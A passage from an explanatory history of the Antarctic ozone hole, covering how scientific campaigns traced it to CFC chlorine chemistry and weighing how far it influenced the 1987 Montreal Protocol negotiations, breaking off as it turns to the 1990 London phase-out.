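The hole's return every spring was just as useful, because anyone who doubted the finding could check again the next year. NOAA's *Common Questions About Ozone* (1994) reported yearly losses of up to 60 per cent over most of Antarctica for about two months. The hole still forms, but Paul Newman, a scientist at the University of Maryland and NASA, said in EGU's *Discovery to recovery* (2025) that the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier.

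But nobody could see the ozone loss or the extra ultraviolet radiation with the naked eye. There were also no identifiable victims, because skin cancer usually appears years after the exposure that causes it, and no doctor could trace a particular tumour to a thin ozone layer. Hardly anyone lived under the hole. Its edge has at times crossed the tip of South America and the Falkland Islands, and Shanklin notes that ozone over the Pacific also thins because of the hole, but the hole itself has never reached Australia or New Zealand.

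Over Europe, North America and northern Asia, the ozone loss was smaller but affected far more people. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988 that these latitudes were losing a few per cent of their ozone in winter. If a 3 per cent loss raised the ultraviolet exposure of 500 million people by 3 per cent, the total increase would be the same as doubling the exposure of 15 million people. By comparison, the hole might double the exposure of the 2,000 people at Antarctic stations. Northern winter sunlight is weak, which would narrow the gap, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave the northern figure at 150,000.

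Yet no one in Paris or Chicago could have noticed the northern loss, and a single station would have struggled to detect it. At a station where the winter average is 350 DU and typically varies by 15 DU from year to year, a 3 per cent loss is about 10 DU. With ten winters before the change and ten after it, the uncertainty in the difference is 15 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 7 DU. The loss would be only about one and a half times the uncertainty, which chance alone could easily produce. A fall of 100 DU, as at Halley, would be about fifteen times the uncertainty. Scientists can reduce the uncertainty by combining many stations, but the result then depends on careful corrections and on trust in the people who make them.

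Small instrument errors also matter much more when the loss is small. If a satellite's readings drift by 3 per cent over several years, a 40 per cent fall over Antarctica is still obvious, but the drift is as large as the whole northern loss. Grevsmühl and Briday note that the Ozone Trends Panel found that TOMS data had overstated depletion. Without correction, the maps that made the Antarctic loss clear could not show how much ozone had been lost over Europe and North America.

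## How the hole was traced to CFCs

The British paper of May 1985 linked the Antarctic ozone loss to rising chlorine from CFCs but did not prove that the chlorine had caused the loss. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), who had worked on the treaty in various roles, wrote in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the paper and its authors' presentations "went beyond the evidence". Several atmospheric scientists had explanations that did not involve CFCs. The dispute mattered for the treaty because limiting CFCs could not close a hole caused by the Sun or the weather.

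### Three explanations

Hartmann, Watson and colleagues compare three explanations in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, the Antarctic chapter of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. The first, which extended Molina and Rowland's 1974 hypothesis, was that chlorine from CFCs and bromine from halons destroy ozone unusually efficiently in the cold, isolated air over Antarctica.

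Linwood Callis, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleague Natarajan proposed the solar explanation. The Sun's eleven-year activity cycle had peaked in 1979. At a peak, more particles from the Sun strike nitrogen at the top of the atmosphere and form nitrogen oxides, mostly near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field steers the particles. During the polar night the nitrogen oxides sink into the stratosphere, where they can last three or four years and destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle much like chlorine's.

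Other scientists thought that air currents had stopped bringing ozone to Antarctica, and that nothing had destroyed it. Most ozone forms high over the tropics, and slow currents carry it towards the poles and down into the lower stratosphere. If the air over Antarctica rose in spring instead of sinking, air from below, which contains little ozone, would replace it. To produce the observed loss, the air would have to rise about five kilometres during September. Jerry Mahlman, who directed a NOAA laboratory in Princeton, and his colleague Fels proposed that large atmospheric waves had weakened and were bringing less heat and ozone south, so that the returning Sun drove air upwards. Ka Kit Tung of Clarkson University suggested that particles from the El Chichón eruption had absorbed heat and made the air rise.

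Several observations fitted this last explanation. *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987), a report in *Chemical & Engineering News*, quoted its defenders at length. Tung pointed out that temperatures had fallen wherever ozone had, and had fallen most where ozone loss was greatest. Mark Schoeberl of NASA asked how chemistry that depended on polar clouds could explain a decline that reached as far north as 45° south, where there were no such clouds.

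Measurements could decide between the explanations, because each implied different conditions inside the hole.

| What to measure | If chlorine and bromine destroyed the ozone | If nitrogen oxides from the solar cycle did | If rising air replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Low | High | No reason for an extreme |
| Chlorine monoxide (ClO) | Far above normal | No reason for a rise | No reason for a rise |
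| Nitrous oxide and intact CFCs, which come from the ground | No increase | No increase | Increase during September |
| Height of the greatest loss | Lower stratosphere, where clouds form | Near the top of the stratosphere | Lower stratosphere |
| Later years | Continued loss while chlorine remains high | Recovery as the Sun quietens, then a return | Depends on the climate |

### From inert chlorine to a hole

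The chlorine chemistry known at the time could not explain the loss. The cycle that destroys ozone at lower latitudes needs free oxygen atoms, and the low spring Sun produces few of them at the heights where Antarctic ozone disappeared. Most of the chlorine there should also have been inactive, held in the reservoir gases hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂).

Solomon, Garcia, Rowland and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed how the chlorine became active. They used balloon data to show that the loss lay mostly between 10 and 20 kilometres up, and calculated that reactions among gases could not cause it. Clouds often form at those heights over Antarctica, and other reactions can happen on the surfaces of their particles. The team explored one such reaction, between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, and found that the resulting changes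 in ozone and in two nitrogen gases were consistent with observations.

The process begins in winter, when strong winds circle Antarctica and form the polar vortex, which largely seals off the air inside. With no sunlight and little warm air from the north, the stratosphere there cools below −90 °C. Clouds then form even though the air is very dry. Particles of nitric acid and water appear first, at about −78 °C, and water ice follows below about −84 °C. On the particles' surfaces, the two reservoir gases react:

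ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle. The largest particles fall by about two kilometres a week and take the nitrogen with them. This prolongs the ozone loss, because nitrogen dioxide would otherwise combine with chlorine monoxide to re-form chlorine nitrate.

In the dark, the chlorine gas does no harm to ozone. When the Sun returns in late August and September, its light splits each molecule into two chlorine atoms, which attack ozone. In 1987 Luisa Molina and Mario Molina, the chemist behind the 1974 hypothesis, proposed a cycle that works without free oxygen atoms:

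2 (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

Each round of the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen and frees both chlorine atoms to start again. The formation of Cl₂O₂, the chlorine monoxide dimer, limits the cycle's rate. Because two ClO molecules have to meet to form it, the rate of this step depends on the square of the ClO concentration. At the same temperature and pressure, a hundred times as much ClO makes the step ten thousand times as fast. Anderson, Brune and colleagues used aircraft measurements to find that this cycle contributed more to the ozone loss than any other (*Kinetics of O3 destruction by ClO and BrO within the Antarctic vortex*, 1989).

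Bromine speeds up the destruction through another cycle, which Michael McElroy and colleagues proposed in 1986. After chlorine and bromine atoms have each taken an oxygen atom from ozone, the products react with each other:

ClO + BrO → Cl + Br + O₂

Some of these encounters produce chlorine dioxide (OClO) instead. This gas had no other established source in the stratosphere, so finding it there would indicate that both ClO and bromine monoxide (BrO) were present. *Kinetics of the BrO + ClO reaction and implications for stratospheric ozone* (1988) reported the first direct laboratory measurements of the reaction's rate at different temperatures, which confirmed that the reaction between BrO and ClO could contribute substantially to the hole.

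The explanation also needed cloud reactions fast enough to free the chlorine before spring. Hartmann and colleagues estimate the time a reaction takes as t = 1/(k × v × g), where k measures the surface the cloud offers, v is the speed of the gas molecules and g is the fraction of collisions that lead to a reaction. For a thin cloud, k is about 10⁻⁸ per centimetre, and v is about 10⁴ centimetres a second. An older experiment with chlorine nitrate on sulphuric acid at room temperature had given a g of about 0.0003, at which the reaction would take about a year. In 1987 Mario Molina and colleagues found that hydrogen chloride dissolves in ice and moves easily through it, and that at least one in twenty collisions between chlorine nitrate and such ice leads to a reaction. With g at 0.05, the reaction takes just over two days.

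Ozone destruction stops when spring warmth evaporates the clouds and the vortex breaks up, letting in air rich in ozone and nitrogen oxides.

### The ground expedition of 1986

In June 1986 the US National Science Foundation said it was flying four teams to Antarctica in midwinter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*. Eighteen scientists worked at McMurdo Station, the American base, from August to November. Susan Solomon, who led them, describes the work in *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986*. A group from the University of Wyoming sent up balloons that measured ozone and counted particles. A group from the State University of New York at Stony Brook used a receiver to detect the faint millimetre-wave radiation that ClO and other gases emit. NOAA scientists measured how gases absorb visible light, and a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory measured how they absorb infrared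 light.

The results ruled out the solar explanation. Callis and Natarajan's solar theory required high levels of nitrogen dioxide, but Solomon called the levels in the hole "the lowest we have observed anywhere in the world". The Wyoming balloons showed that the loss was between about 12 and 20 kilometres up, far below the top of the stratosphere. Even Zurer, whose report covered the dispute at length, described the theory as dead for Antarctica.

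Chlorine was in a highly unusual state. Near 20 kilometres, the Stony Brook group found 50 to 100 times as much chlorine monoxide (ClO) as standard models predicted, and the NOAA group, using a different instrument, found about 50 times as much chlorine dioxide. There was little hydrogen chloride. Infrared measurements at McMurdo and, a year later, from aircraft showed that its ratio to hydrogen fluoride had fallen from the usual four to less than one. Air movement would have affected both gases alike, so the changed ratio suggests that a chemical reaction removed the hydrogen chloride.

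In October, the scientists reported to Washington by satellite telephone that they had strong evidence against two of the theories. They suspected that a chemical process was "fundamentally responsible", according to *Scientists seek cause of ozone hole* (1986), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Defenders of the circulation theory did not accept this. David Hofmann, who led the Wyoming group, argued against them. He had found that particles in the hole were sinking, and joked that rising air could explain the loss only through "immaculate transport", which would move ozone and nothing else. Mahlman replied that such particles form quickly and sink through the air, so their sinking shows little about how the air itself moves.

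The Stony Brook group had also weakened its own case. It first reported surprisingly little nitrous oxide in the hole, which would have counted against the rising-air theory, then re-examined its data and raised the figure. Some critics also became suspicious of its ClO measurements, which required complicated processing and gave only a range of 0.5 to 2 parts per billion. All the instruments were, in the words of the atmospheric modeller Dak Sze, "in one place looking up", so they provided little information about how air moved across the continent. At a meeting at a NASA centre in California in June 1987, supporters of the rival theories shouted at each other.

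### Flights into the vortex

The second campaign, the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, was designed to fill these gaps. Its scientific questions, reproduced by NOAA, included whether the effects of chemistry and air motion could be separated. Tuck (2017), the mission's project scientist and a specialist in air motion, recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that it came together quickly. In early 1987, NASA's ER-2, a high-altitude plane derived from the U-2 spy plane, was already measuring the stratosphere from Darwin in Australia. Scientists noticed that the plane could test the main theories of the hole if they added instruments for ClO and nitrous oxide. The mission cost about $15 million and involved more than 200 people.

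The planes flew from Punta Arenas in southern Chile between 17 August and 29 September 1987. The ER-2, which carried one pilot and 14 instruments, made 12 flights at up to about 18.5 kilometres, well inside the layer that was losing ozone. A DC-8, a converted airliner carrying seven experiments, made 13 flights at about 12 kilometres and measured the gases above it. On the first ER-2 flight, the pilot had to turn back at 67° south because the temperature had fallen to −90 °C, cold enough for the fuel to begin freezing.

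Most ER-2 flights went to 72° south at a constant potential temperature and then dipped to a lower level, according to *Temporal trends and transport within and around the Antarctic polar vortex*. Potential temperature is the temperature air would have if it were compressed to surface pressure without gaining or losing heat. It stays the same as air moves up or down, unless the air gains or loses heat, so the scientists could compare equivalent air on successive flights.

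Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, tracked ozone and ClO over ten flights between 23 August and 22 September. At the start, ClO in the vortex had reached about 800 parts per trillion, but only about 15 per cent of the ozone had gone. By late September, 75 per cent of the ozone had disappeared in the region of high ClO, where ClO reached 500 times its normal level. If the share of ozone left fell from 85 to 25 per cent over those 30 days, the air was losing about 4 per cent of its remaining ozone a day, which agrees with Tuck's recollection of a few per cent a day.

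The order of events is the most persuasive part of this result. Hartmann and colleagues report that in August ozone tended to be higher where ClO was higher, but by mid-September it was low wherever ClO was high, on both large and small scales. If the air in the vortex had come from somewhere with little ozone and a lot of ClO, low ozone and high ClO would have occurred together from the start. NOAA counts the flight of 16 September, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, among the most compelling evidence. As the plane flew south into the hole, ClO rose steeply and ozone fell.

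Measurements from the same flights undermined the circulation theory. Nitrous oxide, CFC-11 and CFC-12 are most abundant near the ground, so rising air should have carried more of them into the hole, but their levels inside the vortex stayed roughly steady through September while ozone fell. The chlorine explanation required less reactive nitrogen inside the region of disturbed chemistry than outside it, and total reactive nitrogen was 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside and 8 to 12 outside.

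The correlation between ozone and temperature also had another explanation, which is that ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools it. In three models, the observed loss cooled the Antarctic stratosphere by at most about 1.5 °C by the end of September and 6 to 6.5 °C by the end of October. This matches the timing of the observed cooling trend, which appeared in October and November, after most of the ozone had gone. Tung's volcanic particles had been decreasing for several years, but ozone showed no sign of recovery. Schoeberl's question about the loss further north was harder to answer. One possibility was that ozone-poor air spreads out when the vortex breaks up each year, and models suggested that this dilution could lower ozone by about 2 per cent at southern middle latitudes.

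The chlorine would have stayed inactive without the cold and the vortex, but most of it came from industry. Natural sources supply about 0.6 ppbv of chlorine, and the aircraft measured between 0.5 and 1 ppbv of ClO around noon. At the upper end of that range, ClO alone contained more chlorine than natural sources supply in total. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the ozone loss would not have happened without CFC emissions.

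### The Ozone Trends Panel

While the expeditions worked on Antarctica, the Ozone Trends Panel examined ozone worldwide. NASA and four other bodies, including UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, set up the panel in October 1986 to check the Antarctic claim and a 1985 claim, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year globally. Its chairman, Robert Watson of NASA, explains in the *Introduction* to the panel's report that its more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground-based and satellite data on ozone and compared the results with model calculations, as well as reviewing published papers.

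The panel rejected the satellite claim. The two ozone instruments on Nimbus 7 shared a diffuser plate, which reflects sunlight into them for calibration. The plate had deteriorated in orbit, and scientists had misjudged how fast. After matching the satellite data to ground stations, the panel found an ozone loss of 2 to 3 per cent between 53° south and 53° north from 1978 to 1985. The Sun had become less active over the same period, which alone could have caused a loss of 0.7 to 2 per cent.

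For a longer record, the panel relied on Dobson instruments on the ground. It corrected for two natural cycles that affect ozone: the solar cycle and the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds over the equator reverse and return about every 28 months. After these corrections, the yearly average for ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The loss from December to March was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, and was largest furthest north. Models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent.

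In March 1988 the panel reported that, over Antarctica, the weight of evidence "strongly indicates that manmade chlorine species are primarily responsible" for the loss in the vortex. Over the northern middle latitudes, it said only that the changes might be due "wholly, or in part" to trace gases, mainly CFCs. The circulation theory had lost support, at least among these leading scientists. Mahlman and Schoeberl, who had both defended it in Zurer's article a few months earlier, served on the panel and helped write its Antarctic chapter, which describes transport as unlikely to contribute significantly to the overall decline.

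Three independent groups reanalysed the same data and also found a northern decline. According to the World Meteorological Organization's 1989 assessment, their five reanalyses gave average winter losses of 3.2 to 4.0 per cent over the 17 years, compared with the panel's 4.4 per cent. But the result was sensitive to unusual years. The winter loss was about 2 to 3 per cent a decade at most latitudes, but 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points smaller if the data stopped in October 1982. The winter decline was largest over Europe and North America, and there was no significant decline over Japan.

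To test the chlorine explanation for the 1989 assessment, scientists calculated how much Antarctic ozone should have disappeared, given the measured amounts of ClO and BrO and the reaction rates found in laboratories. The result was 60 to 100 per cent of the rapid loss in September 1987. The range reflects uncertain rates and measurements, and left some room for air motion, though the assessment considered the circulation and solar theories ruled out. Scientists were less sure of details such as bromine's share. The panel's chapter had attributed 5 to 10 per cent of the destruction at the ER-2's altitude to bromine, while the 1989 assessment raised its share of the total chemical loss to 15 to 35 per cent.

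Researchers also could not explain quantitatively why the hole had started so abruptly. Chlorine had probably only doubled in the previous 15 years, which could not halve the ozone without some effect that the models left out. Steven Wofsy and colleagues suggested that clouds would release chlorine in bulk only if there was more than one molecule of hydrogen chloride for every two of nitrogen oxides, and that CFC emissions might have pushed the air past that threshold in the mid to late 1970s. By 1988 nobody had tested the idea by modelling 20 years of Antarctic ozone. Still, this uncertainty did not revive the other explanations, which direct measurements had contradicted. The improved calibration of ClO and BrO in *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1991) made the comparison between predicted and observed ozone loss more reliable.

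### Why it took less than three years

The panel gave its verdict 34 months after the British paper, partly because the hole returned every year. Scientists knew where and when to send instruments, and after the McMurdo measurements had not ruled out the circulation theory, they could go back the following spring with equipment chosen to test it. If the hole had not returned, they would have been left arguing over the 1986 data.

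The Antarctic loss was also large, and there were only three main possible explanations, which made opposite predictions about gases that instruments could measure. The northern trend was small, and the solar cycle and tropical winds could produce similar changes. In 1989 the World Meteorological Organization could say that known natural processes did not explain the northern loss, but not that polar cloud chemistry did. Without the Antarctic hole, the case against CFCs in 1988 would have rested on this weaker evidence.

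Researchers also already knew which molecules to look for, because Molina and Rowland had named chlorine as the danger in 1974. The Stony Brook group had published measurements of ClO in the normal stratosphere by 1984, and it used its McMurdo instrument to look for the same gas. Molina and Rowland's hypothesis had not predicted the cloud reactions, but it had correctly predicted a loss much higher up. Solomon (1999) reports that ordinary gas chemistry had by then removed about 10 per cent of the ozone near 40 kilometres. It took 14 years from 1974 to show that CFCs were destroying ozone on a large scale, and only the last three of those years came after 1985.

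Some of the preparation came from the CFC industry itself. In 1972 DuPont, a leading producer, invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the gases after release. Nineteen companies then set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million, according to Andersen and colleagues, who add that private money could be provided faster than public funds. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, through which the companies worked, helped sponsor the aircraft mission and the second McMurdo expedition in 1987. Producers had also bought newspaper advertisements questioning the science in the 1970s, and the British company ICI remained sceptical even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But it was harder for manufacturers to dismiss measurements they had helped pay for, and DuPont changed its position on CFCs within weeks of the panel's report.

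## Whether the hole shaped the 1987 treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol six months before the Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs for the Antarctic hole, yet people often credit the hole with bringing about the treaty. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, international efforts to control CFCs "gained little traction until" the hole's discovery in 1985. In *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a case study for diplomats, Goodman and Bogart write that the hole prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and foreign governments.

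Benedick, who led the American delegation, disagrees. He testified that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. In his view the treaty was preventive and rested on theory.

### What each side wanted

The two main parties already disagreed about CFCs before the hole was discovered. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), the United States joined Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland in late 1983 in the Toronto Group, which was pressing for international controls. The European Community instead proposed a ban on new production capacity. The Toronto Group refused because such a ban would have reduced CFCs too little and frozen market shares, putting countries without spare capacity at a disadvantage.

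In November 1986 the State Department set the American aims for the new talks: an early freeze, later cuts of up to 95 per cent, and regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule. White House papers from May 1987 (*Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, Ronald Reagan Presidential Library) show that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had wanted to control only CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Community supported a cut of 20 per cent.

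The Americans also wanted to limit consumption, while the Europeans wanted to limit production. Robert Reinstein, the trade official who negotiated this part of the treaty, explained why this mattered in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output, so under a limit on production alone its companies could have supplied their home markets by exporting less. Reinstein and a Community official agreed over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both. Their instructions forbade them to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

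By the end of April 1987 a small group of delegation heads had drafted a freeze, a 20 per cent cut and a second cut of 30 per cent. The draft left open whether the second cut would need a majority vote or happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties objected. Within the American government, only the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted it to be automatic, according to the options memorandum that the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, sent to Ronald Reagan in June. Six other agencies wanted a majority vote, and three wanted no second cut on the schedule. Reagan chose the automatic version.

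### What officials argued from

The White House papers support Benedick's account. In a fact sheet for the council's meeting on 20 May 1987, officials wrote that the global implications of the hole were unknown "since the cause is not established". They added that the observations "could be consistent with but are not proof of" the chlorine hypothesis.

The officials relied on computer projections of a gradual loss. One chart projected ozone levels to 2030 under four scenarios for CFC-11 and CFC-12, from constant emissions to growth of 3.8 per cent a year, and assumed no halon emissions. By the fact sheet's estimate, growth of 1 per cent a year would destroy 2 per cent of the ozone by about 2010. The officials knew that the models had faults. Measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the modelled amount by as much as 30 to 50 per cent. But the models gave roughly similar ozone losses for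 a given quantity of CFCs.

The economic estimates came from the same projections and did not depend on the hole. The president's Council of Economic Advisers used the projections to estimate that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, about 8 per cent more, and still seemed worthwhile, with benefits of $106 billion. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, treats this analysis as a turning point in the cabinet dispute. DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) also gives economic arguments a significant role.

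Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wrote in draft testimony of 12 May that the decisions so far "assume that not enough is now known" about the hole to say whether CFCs had caused it or whether it mattered elsewhere (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 2024). In effect, officials had set the hole aside until scientists could explain it. The June memorandum to Reagan does not mention Antarctica and gives 2040 as the year by which most scientists expected significant depletion without global controls. Reagan's formal instructions to the delegation, published by the National Security Archive, concern chemicals "believed capable of future depletion". The 1987 expedition's first results came after the treaty was signed.

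Militello concludes that the British paper had a "negligible impact" on the negotiations. But he cites Benedick's book and one by the economist Scott Barrett, so his verdict is not fully independent of Benedick's.

### The case for an indirect influence

Officials may have the hole in mind even if they leave it out of a memorandum. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, emphasizes "knowledge brokers", who present science in terms that policymakers can use. In her account, the hole changed how people could argue for precaution, even before anyone had shown what caused it. After a large ozone loss that no model had predicted, it was harder to treat uncertainty as a reason to wait.

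Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, describes the people who could make this argument. He credits an "epistemic community", an international network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials who advised governments and manufacturers, and argues that its influence on the United States and DuPont changed the choices facing everyone else. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on UNEP and State Department files. His explanation shows how the hole could have affected the treaty through people who already wanted controls, but it would also work without the hole.

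The hole could also have helped opponents of controls. The fact sheet called it "totally unanticipated" by the models, and sceptics in the administration were already questioning the science. But the hole suggested that the models had understated the danger.

In January 1985 American negotiators described a Harvard theory that the ozone layer would collapse if chlorine passed a certain level, and the European Community's negotiators called this "alarmist", according to Militello. Four months later Farman and his colleagues reported something close to such a collapse over Antarctica. The theory would have been harder to dismiss after that, but Militello names no European delegate who changed position because of the discovery.

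Some evidence from before the signing suggests that the hole mattered. *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 4 August 1987 (Papers Past), reported that scientists' concern had "hastened" the protocol, particularly since the discovery of the hole. It was published before the expedition began its flights, so it was not written with hindsight. In Washington, witnesses had discussed Antarctic depletion in March at hearings recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (1987).

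Thomas also went beyond his draft's working rule. After setting the hole aside, he wrote that early evidence from the 1986 expedition suggested a role for chlorine, and that this "further underscores the need for timely and effective actions". The hole was therefore an extra reason for a policy the EPA already supported.

Reagan's diary is more ambiguous. On 18 June he wrote of chemicals "that are destroying the Ozone layer", in the present tense, but his formal instructions a week later referred only to future depletion. He may have been thinking of the hole, or repeating what Americans had heard about spray cans since the 1970s.

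### Other causes

American law gave the administration a reason to want a treaty regardless of the ozone hole. In 1977 Congress had added a section on ozone to the Clean Air Act that set a low threshold for EPA action. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA, and a court ordered the agency to propose a decision on further CFC controls. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with forcing the EPA to adopt an ozone plan long before the science was certain. Thomas told Congress that the decision would come by May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. In May the agency asked the court to wait until 1 December, partly to avoid disturbing the treaty talks.

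If the talks had failed, the EPA might have had to cut American CFC use alone. The United States accounted for only 27 per cent of world use, so this would have done little for the ozone layer and put American companies at a disadvantage. Even officials who disliked regulation could therefore prefer a treaty that also bound foreign companies. The prospect of having to act alone explains better than any other single cause why an administration hostile to regulation pursued strict international controls, and why it did so in 1987.

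But the hole may have added to the political pressure at home. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with an automatic cut of at least 50 per cent, as Benedick reported in a memorandum that the National Security Archive has released. Some senators may have voted for it because of what they had heard about Antarctica.

The threat of trade measures probably mattered less. Congress was considering restrictions on countries that refused to act, and when Senator John Chafee asked Benedick in May whether his bills had helped the negotiations, Benedick said yes, but a negotiator was unlikely to tell a friendly senator otherwise. The treaty's own trade rules were a stronger threat, but mainly to countries that might stay outside, such as South Korea, so they do little to explain why the Community accepted a cut of 50 per cent.

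Industry's change of position in 1986 made that cut possible. DuPont broke the producers' united opposition that year by supporting an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions, though this was far weaker than a halving. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner attributes the first signs of the shift to growing scientific evidence. He also reports a widespread suspicion that DuPont hoped to profit from substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the 1970s. He adds that policymakers and some industrialists had already accepted precautionary action when the news of the hole broke.

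One argument for the larger cut, based on the economics of substitutes, did not depend on the hole. The EPA estimated that industry could cheaply reduce its use by up to 30 per cent with existing methods, such as recycling solvents, so a 20 per cent cut would have given companies little reason to develop new chemicals. The agency's expert panel concluded in the spring of 1987 that the obstacle to substitutes was the lack of a market for more expensive products. DuPont expected to charge two to four dollars a pound for the main substitute for CFC-12, which sold for about 70 cents. The EPA and others argued that only a cut of 50 per cent or more would raise CFC prices enough to bring in substitutes.

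UNEP, under its executive director Mostafa Tolba, set the timetable. The Vienna conference, held before the British paper appeared, had passed a resolution asking UNEP to restart negotiations and aim for a protocol in 1987, so the talks did not begin because of the hole. Workshops in May and September 1986 prepared for the negotiations. In a 1987 message, evidently to Tolba, acting Secretary of State John Whitehead wrote that "effective leadership in the third round" had allowed the talks to advance significantly, though diplomatic praise is likely to be exaggerated.

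The European Community resisted deep cuts. It had become the leading CFC producer after the American aerosol ban, and its companies earned a good deal from exports. Benedick recalls that company executives sat on official delegations and that a Community instruction was drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. This resistance helps explain why the treaty required only a 50 per cent cut when the Americans had first proposed 95.

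### Without a hole in 1985

The counterfactual has to remove the hole itself, not just the British paper, because other scientists would probably have found the ozone loss soon afterwards. If Antarctic ozone had stayed normal until after September 1987, five things would have had to be true for governments to agree on the same treaty.

1. They would still have met in 1987. This is very likely, because they had set that target before anyone reported the hole.
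2. The United States would still have asked for deep cuts. The law and the models would have been the same, and so would the argument about substitutes. But the goal of up to 95 per cent dates from November 1986, a month after the McMurdo scientists reported evidence against two of the three theories, so the hole may have made the Americans more ambitious.
3. American industry would still have accepted international limits. The fear of unilateral regulation makes this likely, although part of that fear came from a public that had heard about the hole.
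4. Reagan would still have chosen the automatic second cut. This is less certain, because only two agencies supported it. The National Security Archive calls his reasoning in the days before the decision "something of a mystery" and points to the intervention of George Shultz, the secretary of state, the economists' analysis and the weakness of conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal. With less public concern about ozone, the majority-vote option might have been an easy compromise.
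5. The Community would still have moved from a limit on capacity to a cut of 50 per cent. American pressure explains much of this, but the whole movement took place after the discovery.

Even if each step is likely, all five together may not be. If their probabilities were, for illustration, 0.95, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the steps were independent, the chance of the same treaty would be about 0.3. The true figure would be higher, because American pressure drives several of the steps and so they are not independent. A weaker treaty, with a freeze and perhaps a 20 per cent cut, needed much less. By the spring of 1987, the Community and most American agencies supported a 20 per cent cut. A treaty of some kind was therefore likely without the hole, and the automatic second cut was the part most likely to be missing.

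Even without the hole, the treaty would probably also have provided for regular review. This was one of the original American aims, and it was useful because the models were changing and governments disagreed about how far to trust them.

Better evidence could change these estimates. A paper from between May 1985 and September 1987 in which a government or company changed its position and gave Antarctica as the reason would be strong evidence of the hole's influence. Positions fixed before May 1985 are evidence against it. The hole's absence from the June memorandum is weaker evidence against it, since officials trying to persuade a divided cabinet had good reason to leave out a disputed finding.

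Recollections from after March 1988 deserve less weight, because by then people knew that CFCs had caused the hole. Reinstein called its discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations", but in the same interview he misdated the treaty's 50 per cent cut to 1992. In a documentary that TIME describes, Shultz suggested that surgery had helped Reagan to see the danger. Benedick's account is earlier. Haas cites an article, "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster", that Benedick published in the Washington Post in January 1988, two months before the panel's report. But Benedick was defending a treaty that the Senate had not yet approved, so he had reason to present it as an act of foresight.

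West Germany's records might be the most useful. *Nature* reported in May 1987 that the country was working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, which put it well ahead of the Community's common position. If its ministers gave the hole as their reason, then the hole helped to divide the treaty's main opponents before Montreal. If they chose the policy before they heard about the hole, Benedick's account becomes more convincing.

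## From half cuts to a phase-out: London 1990

In the talks before the 1987 treaty, officials judged proposed cuts in CFCs by how much global ozone loss computer models predicted. After scientists traced the Antarctic hole to chlorine, officials could also judge cuts by whether they would lower chlorine in the air enough for the hole to close. Halving CFC use would have left far too much chlorine. Closing the hole required ending production of CFCs and of several other chemicals that the treaty did not yet cover.

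### A new test for a cut

The new target came from comparing the ozone and chlorine records, without a model of the ozone layer. The hole appeared in the late 1970s, when the chlorine loading was about 1.5 to 2 ppbv. By 1989 the loading was about 3 ppbv. The World Meteorological Organization's 1989 assessment concluded that, if polar weather stayed the same, Antarctic ozone would return to near its natural state only if chlorine fell back to about the level at which the loss had begun.

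The models in the assessment could not have produced this figure because they left out the reactions on polar clouds that cause the hole. They could estimate only the slower ozone loss elsewhere, so the assessment gives two measures of each policy: the chlorine loading in 2060 and the modelled change in ozone between 1980 and 2060.

| Policy | Chlorine in 2060 (ppbv) | Modelled change in ozone, without cloud chemistry |
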